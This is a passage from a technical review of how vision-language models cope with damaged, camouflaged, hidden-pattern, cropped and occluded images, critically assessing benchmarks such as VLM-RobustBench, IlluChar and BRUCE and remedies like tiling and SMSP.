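The most likely explanation is that the software enlarged each picture and then cropped it to its original size. At a factor of 6, only 1/36 of the scene would remain. Relevant details would be missing, so the drop would be weak evidence about the effect of resampling. Elastic distortion, which warps a picture like a sheet of rubber, is better evidence that the models are fragile to spatial changes. Its strongest setting lowered scores by 23 to 29 points.

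### How much of the image's contribution is lost

Saxena and colleagues also express each drop as a share of the visual gain, the points that the images add to a model's score:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy on damaged images) ÷ visual gain × 100%

Qwen3-VL-8B scores 90.2% on MMBench with clean images and 42.0% without images, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Its largest drop from image corruption is 30.2 points, to 60.0%. Dividing this drop by the visual gain gives a relative corruption error of about 63%, the share of the images' contribution that the damage removes. On MMMU-Pro, the same model's largest drop is only 9.0 points, but its visual gain is 11.4 points, so the error is 79%.

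An error above 100% means that a model does worse with the damaged picture than with no picture. Saxena and colleagues found two such cases, both for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, and call the damage "truly adversarial". But the damage lowered the model's score by 7.4 points, compared with a visual gain of 7.1 points, and on 532 questions that difference is one or two answers. The measure becomes unstable when the visual gain is small.

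### When a worse picture gets a better score

In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported that models sometimes score higher on damaged images. They applied noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog to images from several benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 23.3% of questions correctly on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning, and scored 1.08 points higher on average when the images were damaged. The newer LLaVA-1.6 improved from 26.5% to 30.7% when fog was added.

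The effect was far from general. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 61.6% on clean MathVista images but only between 52.9% and 57.5% with four of the five kinds of damage. The fifth, fog, left its score about the same. All three models did worse at reading text. On TextVQA, defocus blur reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 77.9% to 54.2%.

Xing and colleagues propose that image damage helps a model focus by removing distractions. They measured the entropy of LLaVA-1.5's attention, meaning how widely the model spreads it over the picture, and found that it generally fell as the damage increased. But lower entropy is weak evidence of better vision, because attention can narrow onto the wrong place, and the researchers didn't show that it narrowed on the questions the model newly got right. Parikh and colleagues interpreted entropy in the opposite way. Their improved model's attention had higher entropy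 than the original's, and they took this as a sign that the improved model used several relevant patches.

Xing and colleagues also decoded the model's internal states for a picture of a germinating plant. At one image position, the final layer decoded to the word "plants" for the noisy version and to irrelevant words for the clean version. This is a single example, and decoding one position doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

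A simpler explanation is that many answers depend little on fine detail, so damage changes some of them almost at random. In VLM-RobustBench, mild damage to MMMU-Pro images turned 2.2% of answers from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right. Because these rates are so close, a few lucky answers can produce a net gain. Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B, the models with the smallest visual gains on MMMU-Pro, also improved most often, in 74% and 51% of the settings. Those settings are not independent, because each is compared with the same clean score. If a model happens to do badly on the clean images, many kinds of damage will appear to help it.

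*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence that models often answer without using fine detail. Many answers stayed the same through seven levels of increasing blur. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, while accuracy on the unchanged answers was 93.3%. That figure is high partly because unchanged answers keep the accuracy they had on the clean pictures. The result helps explain why blur can leave scores intact, but it doesn't show that blur improves a model's understanding.

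### Current commercial models

VLM-RobustBench and the study by Xing and colleagues cover only open-weight models. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested the loss of small details in six commercial models released in 2026 and the open Qwen3.8-27B. They printed random five-character codes at various sizes on plain backgrounds and measured the smallest capital letters that each model could read half the time.

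Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters to be 4.2 pixels high to read them on an image 1,024 pixels wide, and 12.0 pixels high on one 8,000 pixels wide. Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 4.2 and 13.2 pixels. Most of this change comes from the services' own resizing. Claude's current size limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side of a very large image as its older limit. On the largest image, letters had to be 1.73 times as large under the older limit for Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 times as large for Sonnet 5.5. Resizing doesn't explain all of the change, though. The host of Qwen3.8-27B leaves images up to 4,096 pixels wide at full size, but the letter height the model needed still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels.

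OpenAI's default setting does not shrink large images for the two models tested, but it rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches. It rejected 215 of the 601 photographs in a second test, which asked about small objects. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.0% on the photographs that the service accepted, but 50.7% overall because rejections counted as errors.

Vohra and Xu then sent each photograph as an overview plus up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. Accuracy rose by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 83.7%. Tiles also raised accuracy on photographs that Claude receives at full size, by 12.2 points for Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 points for Sonnet 5.5. Vohra and Xu think the tiles help because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole picture.

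Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles and wrong without them, where shrinking had probably removed the evidence. Claude and Gemini models both chose "The image does not show enough detail to tell" about half the time, but the Gemini models gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 on 43–48% of these questions, compared with 5–9% for the Claude models. With the printed codes, no model regularly claimed to read letters that were far too small. Multiple-choice questions may encourage guessing because they always offer a plausible answer. All models ran at a low reasoning level, so the results may not hold when they reason for longer.

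There is less evidence on blur and noise for commercial models, and it mostly concerns charts and figures. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scientific figures. Noise had a negligible effect, and low contrast lowered scores by 4 to 7 points. GPT-5.2 scored 88.9 when the context could make up for the blurred information and 81.7 when it could not. An earlier study of charts, *Losing the Plot* (2025), found much larger effects. Severe motion blur reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy to 45%, and severe defocus blur reduced it to 51%. The two studies used different images, blur strengths and scoring, so their results don't show how much newer models have improved.

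Models can also only partly predict how image damage affects their accuracy. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked 27 open and 6 proprietary models to predict their accuracy on damaged images. Nearly every open model predicted that blur would lower its accuracy, but most predicted too large a drop, often to zero. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their losses much better, though the average loss of the open models was a slightly better guide to these two models' performance than their own predictions.

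### Remedies and their costs on clean images

Tiling works only if the original picture contains the missing detail, and it uses many more image tokens. An alternative is to ask the model which region it needs, then send that region at full resolution with an overview. In Vohra and Xu's tests, this used about 40% as many image tokens as tiling. It scored slightly higher than tiling on Gemini, though the difference could be chance, and up to 2.5 points lower on Claude. Another option for Claude is to send tiles only after an unsure reply, which scored within 1.4 points of always sending them.

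If the original image is blurred or noisy, a restoration program can try to repair it before the model receives it. Xing and colleagues found that this sometimes helps with text. On TextVQA, motion blur reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 77.9% to 61.4%, and restoration brought it back to 70.3%. Restoration did not help with defocus blur. On MathVista, scores were lower with restored images than with blurred ones (48.6% against 56.6% for motion blur).

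Some of the restoration results look like evaluation errors. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored zero on the image questions of ScienceQA after every kind of restoration, and LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 31.0% on MMMU in all five restored conditions. Images restored in different ways would be unlikely to produce such uniform scores. The gains in reading text are more credible, but the study gives little basis for judging whether restoration helps in general.

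Xing and colleagues also tried adjusting each picture's sharpness and a small part of the encoder at the time of use, to make the model's answers more confident. On undamaged images, this raised most scores by 0.1 to 2.7 points. Aiming for greater confidence is risky, though, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer.

Other remedies change how developers train a model. Parikh and colleagues propose latent denoising, which masks some of the image tokens or adds noise to them during training. The model then has to recover the encoder's clean features as well as answer the question. This adds no work when people use the model. Each of three models scored higher on clean images in at least 15 of 18 benchmarks, although two scored slightly lower on MME, a broad test of yes/no questions.

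Latent denoising also raised scores on severely damaged images, for all four types of damage on all 11 benchmarks in the detailed results. But the gains were small compared with the drop caused by the damage. Severe noise cut Qwen2.5-VL's TextVQA score from 81.8% to 34.1%, and latent denoising raised it only to 36.5%. Much of that gain comes from a better model overall, because the score on clean images rose by nearly as much, to 83.7%.

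Robust encoders have caused the largest losses of accuracy on clean images. Developers train them on images with computed noise so that small pixel changes have less effect on the features. Malik and colleagues tested several in LLaVA. On clean TextVQA images, the standard encoder scored 42.9%, while two encoders made robust by later fine-tuning, FARE and Sim-CLIP, scored 31.0% and 24.9%. An encoder trained this way from the start, on a very large set of images and captions, scored 42.3%. The loss therefore depends heavily on how developers make the encoder robust. The main tests used computed noise, so they give little evidence that these encoders would also work better on out-of-focus photographs.

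## Camouflaged objects and patterns hidden in scenes

Camouflage and hidden patterns are forms of information hiding. Both can hide the subject of a picture that is sharp, bright and complete. A camouflaged moth has nearly the same colours and texture as the bark it rests on, so the edges that normally separate an object from its background are weak. In a hidden-pattern image, every house and tree is easy to see, but together they form a word or an animal that a viewer can miss.

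### Camouflaged objects

Much of the research on camouflage concerns specialised models that mark the pixels of the hidden object. In *LAD-COD* (2026), a user describes the target in words and the model outlines it. A separate visual branch preserves weak boundaries and small local variations, which a general-purpose encoder may lose when it summarises whole patches. A detector also has to recognise when there is nothing to find, and *CFCamo* (2026) proposes a framework in which the model either detects a camouflaged object or abstains.

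Fewer projects study models that answer questions about camouflage. *Text-guided Controllable Diffusion for Realistic Camouflage Images Generation* (2025) describes CamObj-LLaVA as the first vision-language model to specialise in camouflage. It was trained on material that GPT-4o produced, so it may also have learned GPT-4o's mistakes.

In *ChromouVQA*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on pictures in the style of Ishihara plates, where a figure differs from its background mainly in colour. The nine tasks include recognising, counting and comparing the figures. People did much better than the models, especially when the colours were similar or a geometric filling broke up the shape. Training a model to match plain silhouettes with their camouflaged versions improved its recognition of whole shapes. These pictures let a tester control the colour contrast exactly,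 but they lack the shadows, foliage and irregular outlines of natural camouflage.

There is little evidence on the newest models. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes an image of a panda hidden in zigzag stripes. When asked what animal was in the image, GPT-6 Astra answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once. Three other leading models also failed on all three attempts, answering "cat", "tiger" or "fox". Su and colleagues think the models relied on local cues, such as the shape of the ears and the colour of the stripes, without combining them into a silhouette.

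The researchers chose the panda to illustrate a type of failure, and a single example doesn't show how often models fail. The full benchmark has 2,876 questions. Three people answered each one correctly, while GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of them in at least one of three attempts. However, the benchmark has no camouflage category, and the researchers removed questions that models already answered reliably, which lowers every model's score.

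### Two messages in one picture

Software can separate any picture into low spatial frequencies, which are broad areas of light and dark that change slowly across it, and high spatial frequencies, which are edges, textures and small print that change quickly. In a typical hidden-pattern image, the high frequencies show a city street while the low frequencies spell a word. Squinting or stepping back blurs the windows and pedestrians, making the word visible.

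Most datasets of these images use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with ControlNet, an add-on that makes the output follow a guide image. The user supplies a description of a scene and a black-and-white picture of the word. The generator arranges features such as dark doorways and bright walls so that the scene's light and dark areas follow the word's shape. A setting called conditioning strength controls how closely they follow it. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) used strengths between 1.2 and 1.4 because people couldn't see the hidden content at lower values and the scenes looked unnatural at higher ones.

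An encoder that works in patches of 14 by 14 pixels splits a letter 600 pixels high across more than 40 rows of patches. Each patch shows a piece of roof or window and nothing recognizable as part of a letter. To read the letter, the model has to compare brightness across distant patches and ignore what each one depicts.

### The first benchmarks

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) introduced IllusionBench, which is unrelated to IllusionBench+. It contains about 32,500 images in which the parts of a scene form an object, a company logo or an icon. As a control, the researchers first checked that each model could recognise the plain shapes. Most models then named the hidden shape in only 10–30% of images. The icons fall into six broad groups, so random guessing would score about 17% on them, and icon scores at the lower end of that range are no better than chance.

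Nearly all the models recognised the scene more often than the shape. Worked examples in the prompt had mixed effects, and models still tended to name the scene when asked for the shape. People identified the shapes in 95.6–97.2% of a sample of the images, but they had seen annotated examples first. Hemmat and colleagues therefore use the human scores to show that the shapes are visible, not to compare people directly with the models.

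In *Illusory VQA*, Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024) built four datasets of pictures that hide digits, clothes, animals and short strings of characters. They included pictures with nothing hidden, so a model that always reports a pattern makes mistakes. GPT-4o identified every animal shown plainly but only 34.9% of the hidden ones. When the researchers blurred the pictures and converted them to grey, its accuracy on hidden animals rose to 84.0%.

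An older model, BLIP-2, scored 93.7% on the blurred animals, and Rostamkhani and colleagues report that it outperformed people, who scored 93.0%. The evidence for this claim is weak, because the difference is only 0.7 points and the human score comes from three people who saw unblurred versions of a tenth of the images. The problem with the digit results is that GPT-4o's score on plain digits covers only 22% of the images.

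HC-Bench, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, is much smaller. The paper reports 112 images, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects, although some descriptions give its size as more than 1,200. JohnnyZeppelin's *HC-Bench* page, which hosts the files, lists the same 112 plus 56 plain images and 53 pictures "in the wild", for a total of 221.

Eleven models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified between 0% and 5.4% of the hidden content when asked directly. A follow-up question that named the hidden content raised the highest score to only 10.7%. Advice to zoom out or adjust the contrast did not help either. Unless a model has a tool for editing the picture, it still works from the same image tokens after receiving this advice.

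### IlluChar

*SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test called IlluChar, in which the hidden content is digits, English letters or Chinese characters. It is harder because telling a 6 from an 8 depends on one small gap, whereas a rough outline may be enough to recognise an animal. The dataset has 3,613 hidden-pattern images, each 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and 512 plain versions of the characters on a white background.

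The backgrounds are either realistic scenes or noise textures. For the scenes, Stable Diffusion and ControlNet hide the characters in traditional Chinese buildings, a futuristic city or a winter valley. For the textures, a program fills the picture with stripes, dots, random grey values, a maze-like pattern or tiny symbols, and changes the texture slightly inside the characters. Large characters are at least 600 pixels across, medium ones 200 to 500 and small ones at most 150.

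The table shows the percentage of images that six models and ten people read correctly.

| Reader | Plain characters | Noise: large / medium / small | Scenes: large / medium / small | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 0.6 / 11.4 / 48.7 | 2.4 / 6.4 / 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 0.9 / 16.4 / 55.4 | 2.7 / 7.8 / 6.7 | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3 | 1.3 / 26.3 / 75.7 | 3.6 / 6.0 / 13.3 | 4.9 |
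| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 1.7 / 17.1 / 74.4 | 4.7 / 4.6 / 12.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 3.1 / 2.9 / 26.0 | 4.0 / 1.4 / 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 1.4 / 1.7 / 0.3 | 3.0 / 3.2 / 9.3 | 3.5 |
| People | not tested | 98.9 / 100.0 / 100.0 | 98.7 / 99.3 / 100.0 | 99.0 |

GPT-5.2 read 89.1% of the plain characters but only 3.3% of those hidden in scenes, while people read 99.0% of the hidden ones. The models failed even though the prompt told them that the picture contained a hidden character and asked what it was. Model size made little difference within a family, as Qwen3-VL-235B did only slightly better than the 8B version.

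Tu and colleagues conclude that larger characters are harder to read. On noise textures, this holds for most of the models, and it fits the patch account, because a small character occupies few patches. But the size groups also contain different characters, because the researchers varied size by using strings of different lengths. The large group has 232 plain images, the same as the number of different characters in the dataset, so it probably shows each character alone. If so, nearly three quarters of that group are Chinese characters. Even on plain white, GPT-5.2 read only 77.2% of the large characters, compared with 99.3% of the medium ones. In the realistic scenes, the small group has only 75 images, so GPT-5.2's score of 4.0% represents three correct answers.

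The human scores come from ten people who could look at each image for as long as they liked. All ten squinted and moved back from the picture without being told to. When Tu and colleagues showed the same people each image for one second, their accuracy fell to 60.0%, still far above the models' accuracy. People therefore also rely on adjusting their view. Some may have remembered images from the first session, which would make the 60.0% too high. Tu and colleagues had removed the 5.5% of images in which the generator had destroyed the character, so the near-perfect human scores apply to images in which the character was still intact.

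### High-frequency attention bias

Tu and colleagues propose that fine texture draws a model's attention away from the coarse structure that contains the message. They call this high-frequency attention bias and support the hypothesis with three measurements.

The first measurement compares the frequencies in the pictures. A Fourier transform expresses a picture as a sum of waves, and the researchers added up the energy of all waves with about the same frequency r:

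E(r) = Σ |F(u, v)|², over all waves with r ≤ √(u² + v²) < r + 1,

where F(u, v) is the strength of the wave that completes u cycles across the picture and v cycles down it. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, a wave with r = 100 repeats every 10 pixels, and one with r = 500 repeats every 2 pixels. The hidden-pattern images had much more energy than the plain characters between r = 300 and 400 and above 500.

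This result was almost certain in advance because the plain versions are characters on an empty white background. Ordinary photographs also contain a lot of fine detail, yet models can read street signs in them. The measurement shows that texture and message occupy different frequencies, but not that the texture causes the errors.

The second measurement concerns attention. The researchers used a method that estimates which parts of a picture most affect the output of CLIP, an image encoder common in open vision-language models. They then took the regions with the top 20% of attention scores. Nearly all of that area lay on the characters when they were plain, compared with 59.6% when they were hidden. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each picture the characters fill. If they fill half of it, attention spread at random would also put about half of the area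 on them.

For the third measurement, an experiment, the researchers left the low frequencies unchanged and removed more and more of the high ones. The share of the high-attention area that fell on the characters rose from 59.6% to 73.7%, and it reached 88.3% when they also shrank the picture. Because they changed only the picture, this is good evidence that fine texture causes the shift in CLIP's attention.

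CLIP alone doesn't write answers, and the encoders of GPT-5.2 and Claude may work differently. Tu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the attention of Qwen3-VL-8B. They could not access the internals of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they estimated which regions mattered by covering random parts of a picture and recording how the output changed. In both models, filtering moved the focus towards the characters and raised accuracy.

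The shift in attention is thus probably not unique to CLIP, but it is less clear that it causes the wrong answers. Filtering also changes the features that the encoder computes for every patch, which could improve the answer on its own. A more direct test would strengthen attention to the characters without changing the picture. When Alzahrani and colleagues did this in *CounterCount*, accuracy rose only slightly.

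Li and colleagues offer a related explanation, that large images produce many nearly identical tokens, which obscure the hidden content. They counted about 1,000 repeated tokens in full-size images and about 10 in shrunken ones. But a smaller image produces fewer tokens of any kind, so the count alone doesn't show that repetition is the problem.

Training can remove at least part of the difficulty. After Rostamkhani and colleagues trained CLIP on hidden animals, its accuracy on new, unfiltered pictures of that kind rose from 42.6% to 94.4%. These pictures kept their fine texture, so the texture doesn't prevent an encoder from recognising coarse shapes. However, CLIP had only 11 options to choose from, and other models improved less. LLaVA, which the researchers trained with a method that needs less computation, rose from 13.9% to 32.7%. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 2,500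 IlluChar images, which raised its score on the rest from 11.6% to 22.9% but barely helped with hidden animals or clothes.

### How SMSP changes the picture

Instead of retraining the model, Tu and colleagues change its input. Their Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception, or SMSP, imitates squinting and stepping back:

1. A low-pass filter removes all waves above a chosen frequency. This blurs the texture, as squinting does.
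2. The program shrinks the filtered picture and places it in the middle of a white canvas of the original size. The hidden character now covers fewer patches.
3. It repeats both steps at three strengths, because the best setting depends on the size of the character.
4. The model receives the original and the three processed copies together, with a note that they are views of the same image.

For a picture 1,000 pixels wide, the strongest filter keeps only patterns that repeat up to 6 times across the picture, and it shrinks the copy to 100 pixels. This removes bands of light and dark narrower than about 80 pixels, so windows and roof tiles disappear but the strokes of a very large character remain. The weakest filter keeps patterns that repeat up to 25 times and shrinks the copy to 400 pixels. It preserves bands about 20 pixels wide, which is enough to keep a 150-pixel character.

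On all the hidden-pattern images in IlluChar, SMSP raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 13.0% to 84.0%. Prompting the same model to imagine squinting changed its scores by less than one point. The commercial models gained less from SMSP. In realistic scenes, GPT-5.2 rose from 3.3% to 50.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 5.2% to 56.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 3.5% to 41.9%. Removing texture solves much of the problem, but the commercial models still misread about half of the characters that people find easy.

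Both steps help, especially with large characters. Qwen3-VL-8B read 77.2% of these with SMSP, but only 31.8% without the filter and 42.8% without the shrinking. The three strengths also complement each other. With the strongest copy alone, the model read 76.1% of large characters and 47.0% of small ones, while with the weakest it read 15.1% of large characters and 88.0% of small ones. A single blur has the same limitation, which helps explain why the filter from Illusory VQA brought Qwen3-VL-8B to only 44.8% in realistic scenes, compared with 77.2% for SMSP.

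Tu and colleagues used small sets of IlluChar images to choose the strongest and weakest settings. The same settings also raised accuracy on other hidden patterns, from 34.0% to 97.5% for animals and from 8.5% to 51.5% for clothes. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) also compares several processed views of a picture, but to detect hidden hateful content.

SMSP has a small effect on ordinary images as long as the model also receives the original. On three tests of general visual questions, scores changed from 47.5% to 46.5% (SimpleVQA), from 71.0% to 68.0% (MMStar) and from 70.0% to 71.0% (RealWorldQA). Without the original, they fell to 5.0%, 25.5% and 44.0%. The main drawback of SMSP is that it nearly triples the number of input tokens, from 1,023 to 2,949. It also increases the time per image from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds.

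### Simple zooming out

Li and colleagues had found a simpler remedy, shrinking the picture to between 32 and 128 pixels and asking the same question. On HC-Bench, this raised the accuracy of all 11 models from nearly zero to between 91% and 100%. They also tried to imitate squinting by changing brightness and contrast. This almost always failed, probably because squinting reveals the pattern by blurring the picture, while changes in brightness and contrast leave the fine texture in place.

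The near-perfect scores warrant some caution. The researchers chose the range of sizes by trying five models on one image that hides the words "New York", and the paper doesn't make clear whether each picture then got one fixed size or several attempts. When a model failed the first question, the researchers asked a second one that named the hidden content. If the scores for shrunken pictures include answers to that second question, a model could have succeeded just by agreeing that the content was there.

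In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested both remedies on FreqBlind, a set of 6,000 images that hide shapes or four-letter strings at three conditioning strengths. They shrank each picture to a fixed width of 40 pixels for the zooming-out test and never named the hidden content. The table shows the percentage that Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified.

| Method | Shapes: strength 1.0 / 1.5 / 2.0 | Words: strength 1.0 / 1.5 / 2.0 |
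|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 1.1 / 5.5 / 12.3 | 0.1 / 0.7 / 6.9 |
| Zooming out | 2.8 / 18.1 / 37.4 | 9.1 / 68.8 / 82.9 |
| SMSP | 12.7 / 40.1 / 47.2 | 17.6 / 80.2 / 92.3 |
| ControlTrace | 45.4 / 65.6 / 69.6 | 28.3 / 75.1 / 81.5 |

Zooming out worked well for clearly hidden words but much less well for shapes, and SMSP did better in every column. Liu and colleagues also tried a range of image sizes and blur strengths. Accuracy was highest at intermediate settings, because too little processing leaves the texture and too much destroys the pattern. The SMSP scores may not represent the method exactly, because the version in this test keeps frequencies twice as high as the published algorithm would for pictures of this size.

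The results at strength 1.0 may also exaggerate the models' weakness. Li and colleagues, who used the same ControlNet module, judged that people could not see content hidden at strengths below 1.2. That limit may not apply to FreqBlind, which used a different version of the image generator. But FreqBlind has no human scores, so a failure at strength 1.0 doesn't show that models do worse than people.

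Liu and colleagues' method, ControlTrace, uses a small separate network to reconstruct the guide image from the finished picture. The vision-language model then reads the reconstruction. The network was trained on 9,600 pairs of pictures and guide images, and it adds 7.4 milliseconds to an answer that takes about 139. Its success on weak shapes shows that these pictures contain more information than the simpler methods recover. But its accuracy depends on how the picture was made. On pictures made with a different ControlNet module, it identified 4.8% of shapes, compared with 22.6% for SMSP.

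Part of the success with words comes from guessing. Liu and colleagues scrambled the letters of real words so that they no longer formed words. Accuracy fell by 34.8 percentage points with zooming out, 23.2 with SMSP and 31.8 with ControlTrace. Some of the drop may be due to the change in the string's shape, but the rest suggests that a model often recognizes a few letters and guesses a likely word.

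These tests of hidden patterns used vision-language models from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to GPT-6 Astra and other models released since mid-2026. The remedies are also specific to patterns in an image's coarse structure. Shrinking a picture of a moth on bark would probably make the moth harder to find, because it removes the faint edges that distinguish the moth from the bark.

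Most of these benchmarks also test only pictures that contain something hidden, so they don't measure false alarms. Liu and colleagues ran a separate test in which the prompt mentioned a hidden object but allowed the answer "none". With zooming out, the model reported an object in 10.5% of 10,000 ordinary photographs and identified only 0.7% of the shapes hidden at strength 1.0. SMSP produced false alarms on 9.0% of the photographs and found 3.9% of the shapes, while ControlTrace produced them on 5.3% and found 36.3%. If one picture in a thousand contained a hidden shape, even ControlTrace would produce well over a hundred false alarms for each shape it found.

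## Cropped and partly blocked views

A crop can remove the evidence needed to answer a question, or keep the evidence but remove the context needed to interpret it. Suppose someone photographs a restaurant receipt and asks a model for the total. If the picture cuts off the line with the total, the model should say that the total isn't visible. If the picture shows only the figure 18.40, the number is legible but could be the total, the tax or the change. The model should check the whole receipt if it has it; otherwise, it can report the number but not what it stands for.

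An object in front of the camera can hide information just as cropping can. A thumb might cover the last line and hide the total, or cover the labels and leave a column of unexplained numbers.

### Cropping from four directions

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, cut away growing parts of a picture in four directions: top to bottom, bottom to top, left to right and right to left. They tested seven models on multiple-choice questions from two chemistry sets and from MathVista. Their traversal index measures how quickly a model gets worse as the crop grows. At each crop size, it averages five terms:

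- the fall in accuracy, as a share of the accuracy on the full picture
- the fall in the variety of the model's answers, which is large if the model starts choosing the same letter every time
- the share of questions that change from right to wrong, weighted by the type of error
- the share of the picture that the crop removes
- the fall in accuracy since the previous crop size, which picks up sudden collapses

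The index then averages these results over all crop sizes and directions, and higher values are worse. Three of the four terms depend on lost accuracy, so the index can count the same loss three times. The fourth depends only on crop size. If the crops remove 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the picture, it adds 0.10 to every model's score.

Rehman and Shafique checked this by recalculating the index without the crop-size term. The results correlated with the originals at about 0.95, so the term doesn't determine the comparisons between models. But it does raise the absolute scores, and that increase can look like an early warning. In one example, a model keeps answering correctly as the crop grows to 60%, while its index rises from 0 to 0.15. Rehman and Shafique interpret this as growing instability, but with equal weights, crop size accounts for 0.12 of the rise.

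The table shows accuracy on full pictures and average accuracy on cropped ones, in percent. It also gives the index for all directions together and for the worst direction.

| Model | ScienceQA chemistry: full / cropped | Index: all / worst direction | MathVista: full / cropped | Index: all / worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2 / 71.3 | 0.227 / 0.269 (right to left) | 69.6 / 63.5 | 0.211 / 0.218 (left to right) |
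| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 / 70.0 | 0.242 / 0.306 (right to left) | 60.2 / 59.7 | 0.194 / 0.201 (right to left) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1 / 42.8 | 0.373 / 0.473 (right to left) | 71.9 / 34.4 | 0.538 / 0.547 (right to left) |
| ChemVLM-8B | 77.7 / 42.5 | 0.269 / 0.294 (top to bottom) | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 / 68.7 | 0.246 / 0.282 (left to right) | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0 / 18.4 | 0.427 / 0.526 (right to left) | 32.0 / 11.4 | 0.320 / 0.342 (left to right) |
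| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 39.4 / 46.9 | 0.259 / 0.276 (right to left) | 32.4 / 38.8 | 0.249 / 0.256 (left to right) |

A model's accuracy on full pictures doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on cropped ones. InternVL2.5-8B matched GPT-4.1 on the full ScienceQA pictures but fell to 42.8% on the cropped ones, while GPT-4.1 stayed at 70.0%. Cropping also cut InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on MathVista by more than half. Yet the model averaged about 69% on MathVista pictures with blur, low contrast, rotation or a centre crop. Centre crops can remove as much of a picture as the more harmful crops, so the lost area alone doesn't explain the difference.

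The direction of cropping mattered more on ScienceQA, where cropping from right to left was worst for five of the seven models. On MathVista, the worst direction was never much worse than the average.

Several models' accuracy rose at intermediate crop sizes before falling, and Claude Opus 4.7 and LLaVA-NeXT scored higher on average with cropped ScienceQA pictures than with full ones. Rehman and Shafique suggest that some crops remove distracting details. That is plausible for crowded diagrams, but problems with the evaluation could also explain the results. LLaVA-NeXT scored 39.36% on the full pictures and averaged exactly the same across all the blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged ones, which suggests that it hardly used the pictures. Gemini's scores don't fit the number of questions that the other models' scores imply, so it may have answered a different sample.

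The results on the harder chemistry set, MMJEE, are even weaker. No model scored above 22% on the full pictures, and the scores are all multiples of 1/46, so the set probably contained only 46 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on full pictures and 13.6% on cropped ones. Rehman and Shafique argue against a software error because repeated runs also gave 0%. But those runs used the same prompt and answer-reading program, so they would have repeated an error in either.

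Some of the failures have little to do with chemistry or mathematics. Rehman and Shafique sorted about 26,000 failures by type. In 3,400 of them, the crop had damaged or removed the answer labels, which were part of the picture, so a model could solve the problem and still not know which letter to give.

In one MMJEE question, a model has to compare the acidity of four molecules shown in a picture. When 80% of the picture is removed, its answer changes from correct to wrong. The response builds a coherent argument on the remaining fragments without acknowledging that parts of the molecules are missing. However, the test counted only the original answer as correct, so a model that rightly answered that it could no longer tell would have scored zero.

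### Objects in the way

Saxena and colleagues included three kinds of blocking in their tests of image damage: a patch over the centre, a patch in a random place and a grid of small patches. On MMBench, the largest centre patch lowered Molmo2-4B's accuracy by 9.0 percentage points and Qwen3-VL-30B's by 5.7. The strongest warping lowered both models' accuracy much more, though it left the whole scene in view.

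It is unclear whether the centre patch's setting of 0.5 means half of the picture's area or half of its width and height, which would be only a quarter of the area. More importantly, the researchers kept every question and its original answer, whether or not the patch hid the relevant object. A small drop in score could mean that the object was still visible, that the surroundings revealed what it was, or that the model guessed well. In the last case, the answer counts as correct even though the picture no longer supports it.

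### When the right answer is "Cannot determine"

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, built a test that separates these cases. They generated 240 furnished rooms in 3D software and placed an object, such as a cabinet, between the camera and a target. The software counted the target's visible pixels, and a target with fewer than 5% of its pixels visible counted as fully hidden. A model could still answer whether a fully hidden target was visible, but the correct answer to questions about its position, distance or size was "Cannot determine". For partly hidden targets, they kept only questions that human reviewers could answer reliably.

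The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2 | 8.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9 | 8.3 |
| Random guessing | 32.3 | 23.3 |

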